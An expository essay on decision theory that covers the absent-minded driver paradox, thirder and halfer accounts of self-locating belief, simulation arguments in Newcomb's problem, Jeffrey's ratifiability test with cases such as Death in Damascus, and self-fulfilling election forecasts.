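*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he gets the same observation at both, and his policy must be the same at both.

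Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. Always exiting gets him 0 and never exiting gets him 1, so he plans to keep driving. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that a driver with this plan passes both exits, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by never exiting. But the probability of 1/2 assumes that his policy is to keep driving. If his policy is to exit, he never gets past the first exit, so he must be at the first exit now and should drive on.

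The driver has learned nothing since leaving the bar, where he already knew that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between the principle that an agent needn't revisit a good plan unless its information or preferences change, and the principle that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff given its current beliefs.

The conflict remains even if he can randomise. Let p be his probability of continuing at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3.

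Let α be the probability he gives, on reaching an exit, to its being the first. Piccione and Rubinstein require α to match the long-run frequency. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips, so

α = 1/(1 + p).

For the best plan, α = 3/5.

### What each calculation holds fixed

If the driver uses the same p now and at any later exit, his expected payoff on reaching an exit is

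α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The first part covers the case where the whole trip lies ahead, and the second the case where only the second exit is left.

He might keep α at 3/5 and look for a better p. His expected payoff is then 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p², which is highest at p = 1/3. He expects 1.8 from switching to 1/3, compared with 1.6 from staying at 2/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1 per trip. Under that policy, he should also believe that he is at the first exit with probability 3/4, not the 3/5 he used to justify switching.

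He could instead require his belief and policy to agree. For a given α, the best p is (7α − 3)/(6α). If the belief comes from following policy p, the best policy is 2/3 − p/2, which equals p only when p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only *time-consistent* policy. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19. If the driver kept revising in this way, he would go from 2/3 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and approach 4/9. Each revision would look like an improvement when he made it, but he would end up worse off than if he had kept his original plan.

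A third method lets α change along with p during the optimisation. The expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The numerator is twice the value of the plan, and the denominator is the average number of exits the driver reaches per trip. This method therefore averages payoffs over exits, and trips that end at home or at the motel count twice because they reach two exits. Near p = 2/3, lowering p slightly hardly changes the numerator but reduces the denominator, so the fraction rises. But the driver gets only one payoff per trip, so he doesn't benefit from reaching fewer exits.

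Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that a careful analysis removes the inconsistency. The driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is, they say, so he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed. Exiting is then worth 4(1 − α), and continuing is worth α(4 − 3p) + (1 − α), where p is the probability that he continues at the other exit. With α = 1/(1 + p), the two are equal only when p = 2/3. Both are then worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

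| What the driver varies | What he holds fixed | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole plan, before setting out | nothing | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| action now and later | α at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| action now and later | α, which must match the result | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| action now and later, and α | nothing | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| action now only | α and his action at the other exit | 2/3 | 1.33 |

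Piccione and Rubinstein had already included the last method in their original paper, calling it the "modified multiself approach", and proved that every best plan passes its test. They deny that it is the only reasonable method. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, they ask why the driver should treat a change of action as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit.

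Their reply includes a case in which the driver does control his later behaviour. At each exit he runs a program that works out the rational policy. He then types Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability from then on. If the answer is to continue with probability 2/3, the alternative is 1/3, and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Typing Y is best whatever the alternative only if the program's answer is 4/9.

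This case damages the original plan less than it seems to. A driver who always types N sees the question only at the first exit, because the replacement program doesn't ask it. Switching to 1/3 there lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. The argument for typing N works only if he believes he would have typed Y, but his policy of always typing N makes that belief false.

Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) goes further than Aumann and colleagues, arguing that a properly stated problem never treats two points on the same path as indistinguishable. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. But this game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff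 is 2, which Piccione and Rubinstein point out is a higher average than the original driver could achieve.

### Thirders and halfers

The driver's belief about his position is an example of *self-locating belief*, which philosophers mostly discuss through the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is? *Thirders* answer 1/3, because a third of such wakings follow heads. *Halfers* answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin.

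The formula α = 1/(1 + p) extends the thirders' rule to the driver. A halfer would divide each trip's probability equally among the exits it passes, which makes α equal to 1 − p/2. Piccione and Rubinstein find that the case is paradoxical under the halfers' rule too. If the driver plans on p = 2/3 and holds the halfer's α of 2/3 fixed, the best p for both exits is 5/12, so he still wants to change his plan. Schwarz (2008) claims, to the contrary, in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox arises only for thirders.

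Whether being a halfer helps depends on how the driver evaluates his options. An EDT driver takes his choice at one exit as evidence that he chooses the same way at the other. If he is also a halfer, he learns nothing about how the trip will end from reaching an exit, since every trip reaches one. So he values each policy at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and chooses p = 2/3. An EDT driver who is a thirder uses the calculation that averages over exits, and chooses p ≈ 0.53.

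A CDT driver needs the thirders' rule instead. He holds his action at the other exit fixed, so with that rule he has no reason to change from continuing with probability 2/3. With the halfers' rule he would settle on a probability of about 0.74, which has an expected payoff of about 1.32. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies the two pairings that work in the driver's case, EDT with "generalized double halving" and CDT with "generalized thirding".

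The second pairing works because a CDT driver who is a thirder wants to continue more often exactly when doing so at both exits would improve the plan. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second, which the driver reaches with probability p, it is worth 3 less. Weighting each difference by the probability of reaching that exit gives (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the plan's value. A thirder weights the exits in the same proportions and divides by 1 + p, so the thirder's expected gain from continuing has the same sign as the slope.

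Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved a general version in 2022, building on Piccione and Rubinstein's proof. A policy is acceptable to a CDT agent with thirders' beliefs if and only if no small shift towards any action has a positive first-order effect on the policy's value as judged in advance. Every optimal policy meets this condition, but so do some bad ones. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent who makes two choices, forgets the first before making the second, and does best by matching them in one particular way. Matching them in an inferior way also meets the condition, because changing either choice alone makes the outcome worse.

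The result also depends on how the agent's memory fails. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board considers cases where the situations an agent can't tell apart don't fall into separate groups. For example, a driver might recognise the first exit when he is there but be unsure at the second which one it is. Board finds a counterexample of this kind where the best plan is not the best thing to do on the road. For ordinary imperfect memory, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the modified multiself approach to games with several players and show that every finite game has an equilibrium of this type.

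### Betting against a halfer

Piccione and Rubinstein also give a betting argument against the halfers' rule. An agent goes left or right with equal probability. On the left it comes to one decision point and on the right to two, and all three look the same. At each, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 if the agent is on the left and costs $1 if it is on the right. A halfer gives each side a probability of 1/2 and accepts, expecting to gain 5 cents. But on the right it accepts twice and loses $2, so it loses 45 cents on average.

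Another bet turns this into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Before setting out, the agent accepts a fair bet that pays $1.50 on the right and costs $1.50 on the left. It then loses 40 cents if it goes left and 50 cents if it goes right.

This works only against a halfer who evaluates each bet separately. An EDT halfer realises that accepting on the right means accepting twice, calculates the loss of 45 cents, and refuses. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer finds a similar dependence on decision theory. In games where the payouts from each decision add up, thirders using CDT maximise the payout expected in advance, but halfers using CDT sometimes don't. He cautions against using such results to decide which beliefs are correct.

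### Suspecting that one is the simulation

In 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested using self-locating belief to argue that a CDT agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and others have developed the argument. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

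Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, set out the calculation. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, an average gain of $499,500. Taking one box is better on average whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares about the money the real one receives.

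The argument also changes what CDT recommends when both boxes are transparent and Drescher's predictor shows a simulated agent a full box. An agent that plans to take both boxes then sees a full box only if it is the simulation. Taking one box would cause the real agent to find the million, so a CDT agent that understands this can't keep to its plan of taking both.

The choice between halving and thirding matters when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. This predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, both take one box. If the transparent box held $400,000, the policy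 of taking one box would still be better, averaging $750,000 rather than $650,000. A CDT thirder would take one box, expecting to gain about $67,000 by doing so, but a CDT halfer would expect to lose $50,000 by taking one box and would therefore take both.

### When no literal simulation exists

Many predictors don't run simulations, and people's choices can be linked just because they think alike. Cooper and colleagues ask when an agent can treat such a link as if it came from simulations. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*, and describe the link with a function F that maps the agent's policy to the dependant's policy.

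In one of their examples, Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora, who faces the same choice. Dorothea gets 3 if neither testifies, 5 if only she does, 0 if only Theodora does, and 2 if both do. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as staying silent only if she does so both times. When Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability

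F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder in Dorothea's position assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Her best policy is to stay silent with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 and is acceptable under CDT. Always testifying, worth about 2.08, is also acceptable under CDT, and so is staying silent with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst of all policies and is worth about 1.68.

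An exact model of this kind exists only if F is a polynomial whose coefficients can all be written as non-negative. If F is merely continuous, the agent can use a series of simulation models that approximate F increasingly closely, and some acceptable policies of these models approach the best plans for the real problem. If F is differentiable, the agent needs to match only F's slope at the policy it expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues build this into a rule called *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, which weights the probability of being a dependant by how strongly the dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Every best plan is then acceptable to a CDT agent.

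This approach can fail when the links are discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, CDT rejects the single best policy under every rule for self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, the rule must give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that may exist, and must treat the agent's choice as making that copy's matching action more likely. Second, it must give no probability to situations that can't occur under the agent's policy.

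They also assume that, once the policies are settled, each action is drawn independently, and they show that this assumption can't be dropped. Correlated randomisation can make a CDT agent want to abandon its best policy. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to take one of two closed boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. The simulation and the agent share the same random draw, so they always choose alike. Any box the agent takes is then empty, and its best policy is to take neither. But a CDT agent that expects to follow this policy holds the simulation's choice fixed at taking neither. If the agent is real, it expects taking a box to gain 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If it is the simulation, taking a box changes nothing, because it expects the real agent to take neither. It therefore wants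 to take a box as long as it gives any probability to being real.

### Whether beliefs should be set this way

The thirders' rule gives the driver the actual proportion of exits that are first exits, which anyone watching many trips could check. This supports the rule regardless of its consequences for action. The same holds for a predictor that really runs simulations, because thirders' beliefs are accurate across all the runs, as subjective-state calibration requires.

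This support weakens when there are no simulations to count. Cooper and colleagues offer a functionalist reason to keep reasoning this way anyway. If an agent should decide whether to identify with something based only on how that thing behaves, it might treat an accurate prediction of its choice as a copy of itself. But this can require strange beliefs. If twins face the same dilemma in differently coloured shoes, each can see which twin she is. CDT may then reject the best plan unless each gives some probability to being the other twin.

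The probabilities are also partly arbitrary. In a second version of the twins' problem, F involves a square root, so no finite number of simulations reproduces it exactly. Cooper and colleagues analyse this version with two methods, which give Dorothea a probability of 1/3 or 1/6 of being herself when she expects to stay silent. Both methods support the same choice because they also differ in how much they assume her action changes Theodora's. Dorothea could not find out which probability is right by counting anything, whereas an observer could determine the driver's α by counting exits.

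## Choices that remain best once they are predicted

The absent-minded driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 can still approve his plan on the road, because neither continuing nor exiting looks better to him given what the plan implies. Philosophers had already proposed this kind of stability as a test for decisions in general. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Richard Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if the chosen act still looks best after the agent takes into account that she has decided on it.

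### Jeffrey's test

To apply the test, the agent supposes that she has decided on a certain act and works out what this decision would tell her about the world. She then compares all her options in the light of that information. If another option looks better, the decision fails. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let K stand for a state of the world that the agent can't influence, and let V(B & K) be the value of doing B in that state. If the agent supposes that she has decided on A, the expected value of B is

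U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B & K),

where the sum runs over all the states. The decision to do A is ratifiable when U(A | A) is at least as large as U(B | A) for every option B.

If an agent supposes that she has decided on A, the ratifiability test uses P(K | A) to evaluate both A and B. Like CDT, it applies the same probabilities to both acts, whereas EDT would use P(K | B) to evaluate B. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes that she has decided on one box expects to find the million. Given that expectation, taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she supposes that she has decided on both boxes, she expects the opaque box to be empty. Taking it alone would then cost her $1,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

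Jeffrey wanted this result because Newcomb's problem had convinced him that his own evidential theory sometimes recommended the wrong act. He meant ratifiability to correct the theory without relying on causal judgement. Skyrms points out that the correction does need causal judgement, because someone has to say which states the agent cannot influence.

Bell and colleagues apply the test to policies, treating the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Let q(a) be the expected value of action a when the agent's policy is π. Then π is *strongly ratifiable* if every action to which it gives positive probability maximises q. This is close to what decision theorists usually mean by "ratifiable".

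### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) contains a problem that shows why an agent may need to randomise to pass the test. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting what the man will do.

In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the man flees to Aleppo with probability a, and Death goes there with the same probability. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. Staying therefore has an expected value of 10a, and fleeing 10(1 − a). If the man decides to stay in Damascus, he should expect Death there and would rather flee, and the reverse holds if he decides to flee. Only a = 1/2 is ratifiable, because both options then have an expected value of 5. This is also his best policy, since either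 definite choice gets him killed.

In the asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Fleeing then has an expected value of 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a, while the expected value of staying is still 10a.

| Probability of Aleppo | Damascus pays | Aleppo pays | Policy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

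The two cities are equally good only when 10a = 10 − 5a, so a = 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy. The policy's value is (1 − a) × 10a + a × (10 − 5a) = 20a − 15a², which is also highest at a = 2/3.

The best policy need not be ratifiable, as a close variant of the case shows. In Harper's (1986) *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, a traveller loses 100 if he meets Death but gains 5 by staying in Damascus. If Death again matches the traveller's probabilities, the two cities are equally good when he stays with probability 0.525, which gives him an average of −47.5. Staying with probability 0.5125 gives a slightly better average, about −47.47, but Damascus then looks better than Aleppo. Harper says the traveller's deliberation would settle at 1/2. That mixture guarantees an average of −47.5 whichever city Death picks, but if the traveller expects Death to match it,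 Damascus looks better by 5.

### When a ratifiable policy exists

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous policy-dependent environment has a ratifiable policy. For each policy π, let R(π) be the set of policies that use only actions that are best when π is in force. A policy π is ratifiable exactly when it belongs to R(π), so the proof consists of showing that R meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

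As before, the policies form a compact convex set, and each R(π) is convex. There are finitely many actions, so at least one is best, and R(π) is never empty. To show that R has a closed graph, suppose that policies πₙ converge to π and that policies ρₙ, each in R(πₙ), converge to ρ. If ρ gives an action positive probability, then so does ρₙ for all large enough n, so the action is best under those πₙ. Action values change continuously with the policy, so the action is also best under π. Therefore ρ belongs to R(π), and R has a fixed point by the theorem.

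In the asymmetric Damascus problem, R contains only "flee" when a is below 2/3, only "stay" when a is above 2/3, and every mixture when a is exactly 2/3. Without continuity, such a crossing point may not exist. Suppose that Death goes wherever the man is more likely to be, and to Aleppo if the odds are even. Damascus is then safe whenever a is at least 1/2, and Aleppo is safe whenever a is lower. The man therefore always has reason to move to one pure choice or the other, but neither pure choice remains best once it is predicted. With the original payoffs, his best policy is still a = 1/2, under which he survives half the time. That policy isn't ratifiable, because under it he could survive for certain by staying.

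A ban on randomising has the same effect. Skyrms describes a Mean Demon who punishes an agent for doing what he predicted. She loses 50 if she does act 1 as predicted, and 100 if she does act 2 as predicted, so neither act is ratifiable. If the demon could predict only her probabilities, doing act 1 with probability 2/3 would be ratifiable, with an average loss of about 33. Skyrms warns that this escape may not work, because randomising might carry a penalty large enough to make a definite act better, or the demon might foresee the random device's outcome.

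### Deliberating towards a stable choice

The existence proof doesn't tell an agent how to find a ratifiable policy. Skyrms models deliberation as a process that can lead to one. The agent starts with some credence that she will perform each act, works out the acts' expected values, and raises her credence in those that do better than average. Her new credences are evidence about what a predictor has foreseen, so she works out the values again. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives one such rule, for cases where all the values are positive:

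new P(A) = old P(A) × U(A) / average U,

where the average weights each act by its old probability.

Suppose the man in the asymmetric Damascus problem begins with even odds. Fleeing is worth 7.5, while the average of his options, weighted by his credences, is 6.25, so his credence that he will flee rises to 0.6. Fleeing is then worth 7 and the average is 6.6, so his credence rises to about 0.636, then 0.652, and continues towards 2/3. If he instead put all his credence on whichever city looked better at each step, he would switch between them forever.

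Philosophers disagree about what an agent has decided when deliberation stops with several acts still possible. Harper thinks she has reasoned herself into being a chance device and, if forced to choose, would carry out the matching mixed policy. His later review, *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), contrasts this with Frank Arntzenius's tentative view that a mixed decision is just the agent's credences about her acts at the end of deliberation. Joyce likewise thinks decision theory evaluates states of mind. He adds that the agent may then perform any act that still has positive probability, because all such acts have the same expected value.

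Allan Gibbard had objected to that tie because an agent at the stable mixture has no reason to prefer it to any other mixture, although the others would not be ratifiable if she adopted them. Joyce accepts the tie, but whether it is harmless depends on what the predictor can see. The man averages 6.67 however he breaks the tie if Death responds only to his final credences, but fleeing is worth only 5 if Death can also foresee that he always breaks the tie by fleeing.

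### Stable policies that pay badly

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever the probability x that the agent takes one box. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to always take both boxes (x = 0), which earns 5, while the best policy is to always take one (x = 1), which earns 10.

An agent who deliberates by Joyce's rule moves away from the best policy. If she starts with a credence of 0.9 that she will take one box, her expected payoff is 9.5. Her credence drops to about 0.85 in the first round and continues towards zero, and her expected payoff falls towards 5. Each step looks like an improvement given what she believes at the time, as each of the absent-minded driver's revisions did.

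Bell and colleagues also define a weaker condition. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes have the same expected value, regardless of the value of the actions it never takes. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. The condition matters for learning agents that rarely try alternatives.

Some optimal policies fail even this condition. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes action 1 with probability x and otherwise takes action 2. Both actions carry a penalty of 100(x − 1/2)², but action 1 also gives a reward of 1. The best policy is x = 0.505, with an expected reward of about 0.50. This policy isn't weakly ratifiable, because action 1 gives 1 more than action 2 whatever x is. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take action 1 every time, which gives a reward of −24.

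Randomising can also answer an apparent counterexample to ratifiability. Harper discusses a case by Reed Richter in which two partners each choose one of two options. Each gets 10 if both choose the first, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose the second. You expect your partner to do whatever you do. Richter argues that you should choose the first option, as EDT recommends, yet this isn't ratifiable, because if your partner is choosing the first you would do better with the second. Harper answers that choosing the first with probability about 0.924 is ratifiable and has an expected value of 16.8. This is more than the 10 from Richter's choice, provided that your partner uses the same probabilities but randomises independently.

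### Egan's cases

In 2007, Andy Egan published several cases that he took to be counterexamples to CDT. Joyce assigns numbers to one of them, the *Murder Lesion*. A would-be assassin can shoot at a king or refrain. Killing him would bring a golden age, worth 10. If she misses, he will have her tortured, worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. In her population, 30 per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss whenever they shoot, and 70 per cent of people with the lesion shoot. Among people without it, only 10 per cent shoot, and they never miss.

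Before she leans either way, the assassin gives herself a 30 per cent chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. Egan concludes that CDT tells her to shoot, and he thinks shooting is plainly irrational. But neither decision is ratifiable. Of those who shoot, 75 per cent have the lesion, so shooting is worth −5 if she supposes that she has decided to shoot. Of those who refrain, only 12.5 per cent have it, so shooting is worth 7.5 if she supposes that she has decided to refrain.

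Joyce denies that CDT recommends shooting. In his view, CDT specifies how an agent should evaluate her acts at any moment, but she should act on that evaluation only once it reflects all the available evidence about what her acts would cause. The fact that she now favours shooting is evidence that she has the lesion. Ignoring this evidence is like taking another card in blackjack without looking at the one already dealt face down, a comparison repeated in Harper's review. She should keep revising her evaluation until its result gives her no new evidence. This happens when she gives the lesion a probability of 1/2. Both acts are then worth 0, and she may do either.

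Her final credence in shooting depends on what she holds fixed while she revises it. If she holds fixed the proportions of shooters and non-shooters who have the lesion, her credence ends at 0.6. If she holds fixed the proportions of people with and without the lesion who shoot, it ends at 0.4. Joyce favours the second method but admits that he has no principled argument against the first.

Tossing a coin doesn't help the assassin, because the toss is unrelated to the lesion. It helps the man in Damascus because Death responds to his probabilities. If the assassin decides to toss a coin, her chance of having the lesion stays at 30 per cent, and shooting outright looks better than tossing. The existence theorem doesn't apply, because her chance of having the lesion jumps as soon as she moves from a pure choice to a mixture. In a similar case by Gibbard, the probability that the agent has a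 harmful gene rises continuously with the agent's chance of smoking, and a ratifiable mixture exists.

In another of Egan's cases, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan reports that almost everyone finds pressing irrational, while some people lack a clear view about the assassin case. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds the counterexamples compelling and proposes a new theory that stays as close as possible to CDT. Harper suspects that moral qualms about killing influence people's intuitions even when they are told to set morality aside.

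The stable state may also leave the agent open to regret. Arntzenius (2007) holds in *No Regrets* that it is irrational to make a decision you can already tell you will regret. Joyce rejects this for cases like the assassin's, where learning that she has performed either act will make the other look better. He sees nothing irrational in regret that no option would avoid. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius and David Wallace's account of mixed decisions relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many such cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

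Philosophers still use this approach to defend CDT. Adam Elga argues that no single set of beliefs can lead a CDT agent both to bet on laws of nature she is confident in and to take both boxes in a Newcomb problem built from the same laws. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that Elga's proof assumes the agent evaluates both choices from the same starting beliefs, an assumption the agent need not accept if deliberation changes her beliefs.

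### Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

These models require the agent to assign probabilities to acts she is still choosing between. Isaac Levi holds that she can't, because "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he allows a deliberating agent to be certain that she will take exactly one of her options, but not to have a credence in each. Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* quotes Levi's example of Sam, who is certain that he won't hand over his wallet. Handing it over is then not possible as far as Sam is concerned, so it isn't one of his options. Levi also argues that if a rational agent did assign probabilities to her options, each probability would have to be 0 or 1.

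A result that Skyrms calls the ratifiability lemma makes this objection more pressing. Suppose an agent knows that she will maximise expected utility after receiving some information, and knows which act she would choose for each thing she might learn. Then she must already give every unratifiable act a probability of zero. If she would choose A after any of several discoveries, A is best given each of them, and so it is best given only that one of them occurs. Learning that she chooses A tells her exactly that one of them occurs, so A is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is certain from the start that she won't take only one box. If Levi is right, one-boxing isn't an option for her and she has nothing to deliberate about.

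Baker answers part of the objection by distinguishing between sources of the prediction. An agent can know what she will do because she has deliberated and reached a conclusion, and this knowledge doesn't conflict with her deliberation. Deliberation becomes pointless only if she is already certain on other grounds, such as a brain scan or an infallible oracle. A writer who merely expects not to finish a paper without a deadline can still sensibly consider whether to finish it, since thinking about it might make the difference this time. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting an action from deciding on it by the reasons for each. A person predicts that she will do something based on considerations that show it to be likely, while her reasons for deciding to do it are of another kind.

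For Joyce, an agent's probabilities for her own acts are predictions while she deliberates, but once she has settled they measure how strongly she is motivated towards each act. An assassin who ends with a probability of 0.4 for shooting believes that people with her motives shoot 40 per cent of the time, but she need not believe that her own chance of shooting is 40 per cent.

Levi's objection applies to this picture of deliberation much more than to the test for policies. The probabilities in a policy describe how it selects actions. A programmer can check whether a policy is ratifiable by calculating what each action would be worth if the program followed that policy, without anyone having to hold a credence about a choice that is still open.

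### A condition on belief and a rule of choice

The ratifiability lemma describes what an agent can correctly believe about herself if she compares acts causally, holding her beliefs about the world fixed. For such an agent, a policy π is ratifiable exactly when it meets the consistency condition, which requires π to be among the best policies given a forecast of what π brings about. An EDT agent that expects to take one box and find a million is also right about both, yet its policy isn't ratifiable. An unratifiable choice therefore doesn't show that an agent's forecast is wrong, and one-boxers can reject the ratifiability test without giving up accurate beliefs.

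Harper argues that agents should choose whichever of their ratifiable options has the highest causal expected utility, even if an unratifiable option currently looks better, because committing oneself to an unratifiable option is evidence that the commitment is irrational. When no option is ratifiable, he thinks CDT makes no recommendation. Skyrms says that an agent who sees that she has no ratifiable option may as well take the option with the highest current expected utility, despite the regrets she anticipates. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, distinguishes choosing an act from performing it. On his view, an agent without ratifiable options must remain undecided, and if something other than rational choice breaks the deadlock, she performs an act that she never chose.

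A game with three shells, which Skyrms devised, shows how much the rule depends on randomising. A very good predictor puts money under the shells according to which one it expects the agent to take:

| Prediction | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shell 1 | $0.10 | nothing | nothing |
| shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

If the agent can't randomise, her only ratifiable choice is shell 1, which earns ten cents, although either of the other shells would almost certainly earn at least $10. A similar case by Anil Gupta led Egan to give up his initial support for ratifiability as a constraint. Harper replies that the agent should randomise between shells 2 and 3. If the predictor's forecasts follow her probabilities, taking shell 2 two-thirds of the time is ratifiable and worth about $73.

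The rule can also give different results depending on what counts as a single choice. Schwarz describes an agent who faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. She may take one box, take both, or let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. She must then bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If she chooses a plan for both steps at once, the only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If she chooses one step at a time, she can take one box, since the other is empty, and then bet that the prediction was right, for a total of $125, which is $50 more than she gets by planning both steps together.

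## Self-fulfilling predictions and the choice between them

A published election forecast may change how people vote, so it is accurate only if it matches the result after voters have reacted to it. Social scientists once suspected that forecasters could make such a forecast accurately only by luck. If a forecaster adjusts the number to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the new number instead, and the corrections never seem to end.

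### Forecasts that the public reads

Herbert Simon showed in a 1954 paper that an election forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the vote, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed the same for social events more generally. Let P be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share and R(P) the share the candidate then receives. The forecast is correct when P = R(P), that is, when P is a fixed point of R. A vote share lies between 0 and 100 per cent, so if R is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast.

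Suppose a candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast is published, she loses half a point to sympathy for the underdog for every point by which it exceeds 50, so a forecast of P per cent gives her a vote share of R(P) = 56 − 0.5(P − 50). A forecast of 56 is self-defeating because publishing it lowers her share to 53. A forecast of 54 is correct because she gets 54 when it is published.

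The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated correction will find the right number. Roger Buck read it that way, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. If each point the forecast is above 50 lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points instead, the correct forecast is 52.4. But a forecaster who starts at 56 and keeps changing her forecast to match the latest result goes to 47, then 60.5, then 40.25. She gets further from 52.4 each time, so she has to solve the equation before she publishes.

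If voters' reaction to the forecast is discontinuous, a self-fulfilling forecast may not exist. Suppose the candidate gets 45 per cent of the vote whenever the forecast puts her above 50, because her supporters stay at home, and 55 per cent otherwise, because they turn out in force. Every forecast above 50 is then too high, and every forecast of 50 or less is too low. Simon thought that real reactions are normally continuous. This is plausible for a large electorate, since a forecast that changes one voter's mind leaves most other voters' minds unchanged.

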